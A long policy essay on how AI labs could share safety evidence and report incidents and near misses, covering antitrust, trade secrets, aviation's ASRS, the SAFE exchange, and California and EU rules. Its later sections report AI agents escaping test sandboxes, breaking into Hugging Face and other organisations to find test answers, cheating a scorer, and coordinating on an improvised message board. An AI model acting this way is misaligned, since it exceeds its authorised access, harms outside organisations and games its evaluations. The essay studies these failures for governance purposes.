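US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, such as fixing prices or limiting output. Sharing safety evidence is usually very different from such agreements. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise concerns. As Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, the statement covered technical information, such as attack signatures and defenses, and not prices, output, customers, costs or strategic plans.

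Most of what the Forum calls vulnerabilities and threats would pass this test. Capabilities of concern are harder to judge, because a lab that warns its rivals that an unreleased model can break into well-defended networks also tells them how advanced the model is, and perhaps what the lab will sell next. The 2014 statement may not settle whether labs can share information about capabilities, release dates or the pace of development.

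Labs have had little official guidance on cases like this. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They had asked for comments on new ones but had not issued any by July 2026, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*. In April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to discuss the labs' cooperation on distillation but said that his division monitored such matters (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). People familiar with that cooperation told reporters that legal uncertainty was limiting what the labs shared.

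In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that labs could hold certain safety conversations and coordinate a slower pace of development. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, likewise said the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

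The disagreement is therefore mostly about labs agreeing to slow down together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such an agreement as a deal to restrict output, and that existing legal protection for joint research is only partial. An agreement to exchange test results and failures is much safer legally, as long as it leaves out release plans.

Labs that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. That statement does not bind private plaintiffs. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September 2026 lawsuit that accused the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. The suit is about the pace of development,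 but plaintiffs in such a case could demand records of anything the labs had told one another.

Antitrust law also gives labs a reason to keep their methods separate. Mondaq advises companies to define a collaboration narrowly and to keep making their own decisions. Labs run less legal risk if each decides alone how to respond to the evidence it receives than if all of them promise to install the same filter. Deciding alone also makes their methods more likely to stay different.

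### What trade secrets do to the exchange

In the US a company can protect a trade secret only while it takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. To keep that protection, a lab can tell a rival about a valuable technique only if the rival has a firm duty to keep it confidential, and many labs will prefer to say nothing.

Recipients have reason to be careful too. If a lab reads about a rival's safeguard and later builds something similar, the rival may accuse it of theft. A dated repair plan filed with the auditor could serve as evidence that the recipient had the idea independently.

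Both sides thus have an interest in sharing outcomes without techniques. But the sender may leave out so much that the recipient can't interpret the outcome. A report that "our monitor missed 30% of sabotage attempts" is of little use to anyone who doesn't know what counted as sabotage or how hard the attempts were to spot.

### Separating a result from its procedure

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on evaluations of biological risk proposes dividing such a report into three tiers, from public to private, though for a different purpose. Suppose a lab finds that its model solves 70% of a set of virology troubleshooting problems, compared with 40% for human experts (these figures are invented). The tiers would divide the evidence roughly as follows.

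| Who may read it | What they learn in this example |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The two scores, which model the lab tested, the general kind of test, its limitations and a harmless sample question |
| Trusted networks, including governments, researchers and other developers | How the lab designed the test, which route to a weapon it had in mind, and how it got the best performance out of the model |
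| The developer, and evaluators or security agencies that need the information for a decision | The private questions, the training data and any specific prompt that defeats the model's safeguards |

A rival that reads only the public part learns the outcome and can design its own test to check its model. The tier can change with the result. If a finding would reveal an exploitable weakness, the lab holds it back until it has fixed the weakness, or for a set period such as 12 months. In the meantime, it can tell the trusted network that a model can be exploited without revealing which model or how.

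The middle tier is poorly suited to keeping methods independent. The Forum sorted information by how much it could help someone misuse biology, so it grouped rival developers with government agencies. A rival that receives the detailed design of a test is likely to build a similar one and miss the same things. The Forum even suggests that labs may sometimes share private evaluation datasets through networks like its own.

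An agreement meant to protect variety should divide this tier by reader. Government institutes and independent researchers could see the full procedure, while other labs received the result and just enough detail to judge its quality. That detail might include the number of questions, the human baseline, the known limitations and how hard the lab tried to get the best from its model. The Forum thinks even the public could safely learn how many hours the lab spent on that effort. The other labs could not check the questions for mistakes, so someone with access to the full procedure would have to do it.

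### Common standards

The same distinction applies when labs set standards together. A rule that every lab's monitor must catch 95% of the sabotage attempts in a private test leaves each lab free to choose its monitor, while a rule that every lab must have a second model read the chain of thought prescribes the method. The first kind of rule protects variety better, but not completely, because all the labs would depend on one definition of sabotage, much as Ron and colleagues' coding agents depended on one specification.

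The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could issue either kind. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working with the other two companies on a standards body. By early December, the three had not announced a launch. The plans are known mainly from people who spoke to The Information. According to the summary in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how labs should carry out their voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. Its founders have not decided whether it should run tests itself.

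Common rules for reporting incidents would make the labs' evidence easier to compare without changing how they train models. Accrediting auditors is riskier, because if they must all learn the same checklist, they may overlook the same faults at every lab. The authority could reduce this risk by testing whether auditors can find faults it has planted in a test system, using whatever methods they choose.

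The working group does not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many developers of open models, and some in the industry fear that the body will become a barrier to competitors who had no say in its rules. A company that helps set a safety threshold also influences whether its rivals' models can reach the market. Stan notes that reports of the plan do not specify what enforcement powers the body would have.

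A second source of common standards is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, it calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

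The accord's four layers contain little about technique. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor and no single testing method. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Whether this makes their methods more alike depends on what they write at those meetings.

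The timetable may lead the companies to copy one another's controls. On 3 December the White House announced that they would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company short of time can most easily meet a minimum standard by borrowing another's controls. Several of the six may also use the same evaluator, because few evaluators are qualified to examine frontier models.

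### Meta's case for leaving safety to each company

In September 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected calls for labs to slow down together. He argued that competition and liability already give each company enough reason to act on safety on its own, CNA reported in *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post quoted in the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026).

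This approach lets each lab fix problems without waiting for a committee, and it prevents a committee from leading all the labs into the same mistake. But a lab can have strong reasons to avoid a failure and still not notice it, as happened with Anthropic's reward code. Liability can make this worse, because a lab that describes its mistakes to others creates documents that a plaintiff may use against it.

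Meta cooperates more than the argument suggests. It belongs to the Forum and signed the accord, which Zuckerberg called a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company can remain responsible for its own safety and still tell the others what went wrong, though that responsibility is harder to reconcile with a private body that decides how all of them should work.

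### How the nuclear industry pools practices

US nuclear companies chose to pool practices as well as reports of events. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same combination led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a plant of similar design whose operators had not learned of the earlier event. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979.

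INPO analyses events at each plant and sends the lessons to all the others. It also sends teams, which include staff from other plants, to inspect every site about every two years. It encourages operators to visit one another and copy whatever works best. Its grades are confidential, but chief executives see how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

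Under the two-number model, this makes sense for nuclear power. One meltdown is a disaster however well the other plants are running, so lowering p matters most. Operators have also run a few types of reactor for decades and have good evidence about which practices work. Unlike AI labs, the plants seldom compete for the same customers, so they have fewer secrets to protect from one another. The NRC, the government regulator, also inspects the plants separately and may catch what INPO misses.

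Only the first of these conditions clearly holds for frontier labs, and only for some harms. Labs compete directly, and they change their training techniques within months, often before anyone knows how well the old ones worked. They could still borrow INPO's event analysis and its peer inspections, though inspectors would need to keep the details of what they saw confidential. They could also pool routine engineering practices, such as checking that training code does what the company's policy requires, because these don't restrict a lab's choice of alignment technique. Recommending one best technique for making models honest would be premature.

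### Drafting the agreement

The categories should cover failures of a lab's own training, monitoring and testing as well as attacks by outsiders. They should exclude prices, release dates and product plans. The sender can put the outcome, the test and the repair in separate parts of each report, so different people can receive different parts.

Permitted uses are easier to control if they depend on what is shared. By default, a recipient could use a report to check its own systems for the same fault. A recipient that trains on shared data would have to record this in a log that an auditor can inspect, because such training is how one lab's gaps spread to the others. A recipient would have to submit its own repair plan before seeing another lab's repair. The sender could waive this requirement for a repair that meets the conditions for sending it to everyone at once.

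The Forum's published descriptions do not mention how long recipients may keep what they receive. Descriptions of outcomes are worth keeping for years, because an auditor needs them to see whether the labs' failures are converging. Jailbreak collections and datasets could expire after a year unless the sender renews them. Deleting the files does not remove their influence from a model already trained on them, so the log should record which models were. The agreement must also allow exceptions to deletion for litigation, since a company that expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant records. A neutral custodian could hold the preserved copies where the labs' engineers cannot use them.

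Cybersecurity teams mark documents with colours that show how far each may circulate. For labs, who reads a document inside the company matters just as much. The Forum wants the information to reach the teams that build defences, which is the quickest way to get it used. To protect independence, a lab could instead have a few people outside those teams read the full report and pass on only the outcome and a way to check for the fault. The defence teams would then design a repair without knowing the rival's. This takes longer and loses some useful detail, so during an active attack the engineers who can stop it should read everything immediately.

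## Getting incidents and near misses reported

A sharing agreement sets out what a lab may tell its rivals, but the lab still has to decide to tell them. An incident, in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its authorised limits, is embarrassing to admit. A near miss, which could have caused harm but didn't, is easy to keep quiet because people outside the lab may never learn of it.

### Why a lab would report an embarrassing failure

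Plaintiffs can use a lab's report of its own mistakes against the lab. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that regulators and prosecutors could use it too.

A lab that considers only its own interests will report a failure voluntarily if

B + qH > C

Here C is what reporting costs the lab in lawsuits, lost customers and revealed secrets. B is what it gains, such as lighter penalties or access to other labs' reports. q is the probability that a concealed failure comes out, and H is the extra damage the lab then suffers for having concealed it. Suppose reporting would cost a lab $10 million, exposed concealment would add $50 million to the damage, and B is zero. The lab will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure is above 20%.

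When an AI system harms another company, q is high because the victim may notice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face detected the intrusion on 16 July and OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July, according to a reader's comment under CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had attacked outside targets during tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

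A near miss inside a lab has no victim, so q is close to zero. The lab then has little reason to report it unless somebody raises B or lowers C. Labs sometimes disclose more than they have to. OpenAI disclosed six further incidents in September and introduced a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But the company was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, so this is weak evidence of what labs would do without such scrutiny.

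A lab also cannot report what it hasn't noticed. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. A reporting deadline that starts when the lab discovers an incident would not have shortened the first two months of that delay.

### How aviation gets pilots to report their own mistakes

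In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood a clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had little reason to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA handed the work to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) works as follows.

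1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of something unsafe. The reporter's name and contact details go on a detachable strip.
2. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and look for urgent hazards. If something is unclear, they can phone the reporter.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it without keeping a copy. It also removes other details that could identify the reporter.
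4. NASA adds the report to a public database and warns whoever can deal with the hazard. It also publishes lessons in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*. It has no power to order a repair.
5. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still record it. But it waives the fine or suspension if the reporter can show, with the stamped strip, that they filed within 10 days.

The waiver does not cover deliberate violations or repeat offenders, according to TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, which also lists the 10-day rule. Accidents and crimes fall outside the system, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.

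In CircleID, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical case. He once clipped the corner of a restricted block of airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, but the instruction was to remain clear. Nothing happened, but the same confusion could cause a collision on a busier day.

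NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975 (Wei and Heim, 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*), or roughly 40,000 a year. The total shows that people are willing to report, but it doesn't measure how dangerous flying is, because the waiver encourages pilots to file whenever they think they may have broken a rule.

In the formula, the waiver raises B and removing names lowers C. Pilots also know that a controller may have seen their mistake on radar, which makes q substantial. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores noted that nobody has a comparable view of what happens inside an AI company. ASRS also protects individuals who could lose their licences, whereas a lab probably worries more about lawsuits, which the FAA's waiver would not stop.

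The US railway regulator copied ASRS, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought the scheme was ineffective. A trusted recipient is therefore not enough on its own. Wei and Heim think ASRS succeeded partly because the FAA involved the industry early in the design. They doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete hard and are reluctant to share technical information. Airlines run some other FAA reporting programmes jointly with labour unions, which hardly exist at AI companies.

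### The choices in designing a system

Wei and Heim compared reporting systems along seven dimensions in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The last column below applies these dimensions to a system meant mainly to help AI labs learn from one another.

| Dimension | Main options | Suitable choice for learning between labs |
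|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning, or holding companies accountable | Learning, with a separate system for accountability |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims or outsiders; a regulator or another body | Labs, their staff and outside evaluators, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security, since an agent that breaks into another company involves both |
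| How far the risk developed | A hazard, exposure to it, a near miss or actual harm | All of these, under different rules |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for the most serious events |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that analysts can ask questions |
| Action afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing outcomes with every lab, and repairs only when there is a strong case |

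Few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because a company that expects a fine will tell the regulator as little as it can. Aviation avoids this problem by running several systems side by side. The FAA alone has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

Collecting reports from several kinds of source also makes the record of incidents more complete. In one study of aircraft hitting wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the FAA's reports and added information to another 7% from other sources. An AI lab may have the fullest logs of an incident, but the company whose network an agent entered knows things the lab doesn't.

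The reporting threshold needs careful wording because companies exploit vague ones. When the rules on which safety documents carmakers had to hand over were unclear, some insisted that known defects were not safety issues, and one later recalled cars for the same fault. Many US states required companies to report stolen data unless it was encrypted, and some companies stayed silent even when the thieves had taken the key too. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

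Fear of liability reduces reporting too. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect litigation may keep fewer records, which is worse for learning than a missing report. A reporting system therefore needs rules on what evidence to preserve.

These comparisons suggest designs to try, but they can't show that any of them will work for AI. Wei and Heim looked only at American systems and did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs. Physicians' survey answers about what they would do are also weaker evidence than a change in what they actually report.

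### The SAFE exchange

The most detailed private proposal so far is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. The Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that Nvidia launched in July 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, published a draft of it on 4 August. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face led the drafting.

Members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited someone else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that this was unauthorised. They would also have to report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) quotes the draft: "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Members would have to report an incident even if the agent believed it was in a simulation, so the Hugging Face breach would clearly count.

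The deadlines come in stages:

- **At once:** tell affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data.
- **Four business days:** send SAFE a first, confidential report.
- **30 days:** publish a preliminary factual report, where security, legal and investigative constraints permit.
- **90 days:** provide an update on repairs.

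Staged deadlines let a company report an incident before it knows the cause. Members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and its permissions and credentials. SAFE would look for recurring failures and recommend controls.

The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example but describes it as a system for analysing flight accidents, which ASRS excludes. An Nvidia executive compared the software that runs an agent to a flight recorder, which accident investigators use. In aviation, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates crashes. SAFE would combine ASRS's job with the NTSB's, and it would ask companies to report their own breaches, the equivalent of the accidents that ASRS deliberately excludes. A member that reported a break-in would have more to fear than a pilot who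 reported straying into the wrong airspace, and SAFE has no formal protection to offer in return.

The alliance could not provide that protection by itself. It can promise to keep a report confidential, but only legislation or a court can reliably keep it out of a lawsuit. The alliance is counting on the cybersecurity industry's habit of sharing information about attackers. That habit may not carry over to AI labs, because a company that reports an attacker is usually the victim, while a lab that reports its own agent may be responsible for the damage.

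The draft calls for independent governance, with no company or part of the industry in control, and would admit governments as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that the scheme has no public body without commercial interests to play NASA's role. He also wants lessons to be public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions, because otherwise developers outside the alliance will repeat mistakes its members already understand.

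However, SAFE's planned output includes reusable tests, detection rules and reference configurations, and publishing all of it could make labs' methods more alike. ASRS bulletins mostly describe what went wrong and leave others to fix it. SAFE could do the same for most incidents and publish ready-made controls only for urgent ones.

It is unclear whether frontier labs would take part. In early September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, argues that this should ease worries about Nvidia's control. The alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed SAFE as a current request for comments at that time. Microsoft belongs to the alliance, but Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were still absent on 9 October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia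 defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Without them, SAFE could still collect incident reports from companies that use the labs' agents, but it would miss most of what happens during training and testing.

### What California and the EU require

The law can require reports from labs that would not volunteer them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and the EU's AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report serious events. The EU deadlines given in days below come from a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and Meta has refused.

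| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from a loss of control or from tampering with or theft of model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights |
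| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death and 15 for most other cases, with later updates |
| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
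| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; the state publishes anonymised summaries each year from 2027 | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

California's SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for the answers to a test, and state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law after Governor Newsom vetoed his broader bill, says the gap was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

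OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Such monitoring would help with the detection delays seen in the Philadelphia case, but it would lead to more reports only if the state also lowered the reporting threshold.

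OpenAI notified authorities in the EU about the breach. But *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The code calls for data on near misses only when they appear connected to a serious incident that the company is already reporting.

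Governments therefore learn more than other labs do under both sets of rules. Neither set covers the failure in which Anthropic's reward code gained access to its models' reasoning. In Wei and Heim's terms, that failure was a hazard, a condition that could lead to an incident, and other labs can learn from it even if it harmed nobody. SAFE's list of reportable events probably wouldn't have covered it either.

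The US government has begun building a broader but mostly voluntary system. In October 2026 three federal agencies, including the standards institute NIST, published guidance on incidents in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Such an event counts as an incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, and offers channels for reporting both. It excludes cases in which an attacker's instructions were the main cause.

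One of Anthropic's disclosures that month fits the definition well. During tests, a model that should have filled in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website, none of which went through. Hoefer reports that the White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process.

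California's law may not last in its present form. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that would stop states from requiring AI companies to report incidents. He says Anthropic had been circulating the draft. A lab planning its reporting cannot count on either the state duty or the federal channels staying as they are.

### Whether the law should require near-miss reports

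GovAI's first recommendation is to extend mandatory reporting to near misses. It also wants the rules to cover models in training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent's actions to whoever was running it. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious events, including near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that the repairs had been made and that other labs had learned from the event. GovAI also suggests trialling legal protections for companies that report early, to encourage candour.

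The Frontier Model Forum, which prefers voluntary channels for most near misses, thinks broad reporting duties would produce so many reports that officials would overlook the serious ones. It also warns that short deadlines can force a company to explain an event before it has found the cause. The Forum's members would be subject to these duties, so they have an interest in keeping them narrow, but their concern about volume is still worth addressing.

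Near misses are far more common than accidents. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. AI agents could produce even more near misses. In a hypothetical example, if a lab's agents performed a million tasks a day, and in one of every 10,000 tasks an agent tried to exceed its permissions and failed, the lab would have to send the government 100 reports a day, most of them describing the same few behaviours.

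Reports of failed attempts may be the most useful. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, notes that breaches make headlines, but nobody publishes the cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. Another lab could use such a report to look for the same behaviour in its own agents before one succeeds.

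ASRS partly supports the Forum's voluntary approach, because it collects an enormous number of near-miss reports without requiring them. But pilots report to a neutral recipient and are protected from penalties, while labs using the Forum's channel report their mistakes to competitors. The railway version shows how few companies may join when they see little benefit. Voluntary near-miss reporting by AI labs therefore has no good precedent unless someone first gives labs the incentives that pilots have.

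Aviation also has mandatory reporting for some near misses. The NTSB requires aircraft operators to notify it immediately about certain dangerous events, even if nobody was hurt. These include collision alarms that a crew had to obey to avert a substantial risk of hitting another aircraft, and airliners' close calls on a runway that required immediate action to avoid a collision. The NTSB cannot fine the operator, because it has no regulatory authority. Aviation therefore combines what the two sides in the dispute over AI are each asking for.

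AI labs could also divide reports into mandatory and voluntary ones. A short mandatory list would name events that engineers can recognise without guessing how much harm might have followed. For example, a lab would have to report that an agent had tried to copy model weights out of the company and been stopped only by the last control. It would also have to report that an agent with internet access had run for a day with its monitor switched off, even if the logs later showed nothing wrong. The federal definition refers to "reasonably foreseeable" risk, which is probably too vague for a legal duty, and the carmakers' behaviour suggests how companies would read it. The definition works better as an invitation to report voluntarily. For common events, a lab could send monthly counts and a few representative cases.

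The voluntary channel would need legal protection. A legislature could bar plaintiffs and regulators from using the report but let them use logs and other evidence obtained separately, much as the FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. The protection should not cover deliberate violations or harm to outsiders, because labs could otherwise use it to escape responsibility for a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

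IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests a financial incentive. Developers would pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. This adds to B in the formula. But a lab can hide a near miss and still appear cooperative, so someone would have to check samples of its logs. Employees should also be able to report directly to the neutral body, since an engineer may know about a near miss that the company would prefer not to report.

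GovAI's proposal to follow up on repairs could make labs' methods less independent. An official who has approved one lab's filter may expect the next lab to install something similar, and a lab under pressure will find it easiest to agree. The official could instead check whether the failure still occurs and let each lab choose how to prevent it.

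## What to tell the other labs after an incident

After a lab reports an incident, someone has to decide how much to tell its rivals. The incidents of summer 2026 are a good test case, because three labs disclosed similar failures within weeks of each other, and two of them published enough dates to show when a warning could have helped.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

All the incidents happened during tests of hacking skills, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. The labs switch off some safeguards for these tests to see the most a model can do.

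OpenAI's case was the most serious. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training got onto the internet on 26 May from an environment meant to be sealed. One team noticed at about that time, but the leaders who later handled the problem did not grasp its significance. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test, and concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

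The agents' activity brought down an internal service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, but the agents were online again by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this the next day.

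That announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The test environment belonged to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic informed Irregular and the victims on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The two victims it had managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

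Irregular's environment caused problems for other labs too. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had exploited a real website. On 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company during a test at Irregular. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*. The labs had hired the same tester, and its environment became a common cause of failure even though they had not copied one another's methods.

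Meta has published the least. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* that the company had promised a full retrospective, but it has apparently not released one or said when the break-in happened. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta for a time-stamped account and details of any earlier cases.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident between 25 and 28 July. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

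### What the investigations concluded

OpenAI blamed four habits: cheating, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the agents' behaviour during a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had used the message board. According to Greenblatt's summary (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it. But OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked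 Hugging Face* (2026). The public therefore depends on OpenAI's own account of the signs the company missed in May and June.

Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of its incidents. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. On 9 September it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident and added clearer signs that the target was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

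A lab that relied on Anthropic's July explanation might have fixed its network settings without changing its models. The basic outcome, that Claude had broken into real systems, did not change. Labs should therefore state the outcome firmly in early notices and label any explanation as provisional.

### Three versions of one notice

Suppose that OpenAI had written to the other labs on 20 July. An outcome notice might have read:

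> During a test of hacking skills, our AI agents reached the internet and broke into another company's systems to look for the answers. Please check whether your models have attacked anyone outside a test.

A lab that received this notice could search its records, pause similar tests and warn its outside testers. The notice reveals almost nothing about OpenAI's methods. The most likely harm is that labs would abandon the tests. If every lab stopped testing hacking skills, they could all miss the same danger. But a pause need not be permanent, and Anthropic had restarted its tests with new controls by the end of August.

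A control notice would add the type of control that failed:

> The network isolation around the test failed. Our monitoring had raised an alert in June, but we did not stop the test.

With this notice, recipients could immediately check their own isolation and ask who has the authority to stop a test. However, the repair is easy to infer even though the notice doesn't describe it, so labs might all make the same one, working on isolation and neglecting the unsolvable tasks that kept the agents searching for a way out. The added detail could also persuade some recipients that the warning did not concern them. AISI, for example, had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, so it had no such isolation to check.

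A repair notice would add what OpenAI did next:

> We now run these tests on more strongly isolated machines, restrict internet access, and use more computing power to monitor the agents' reasoning for signs of danger.

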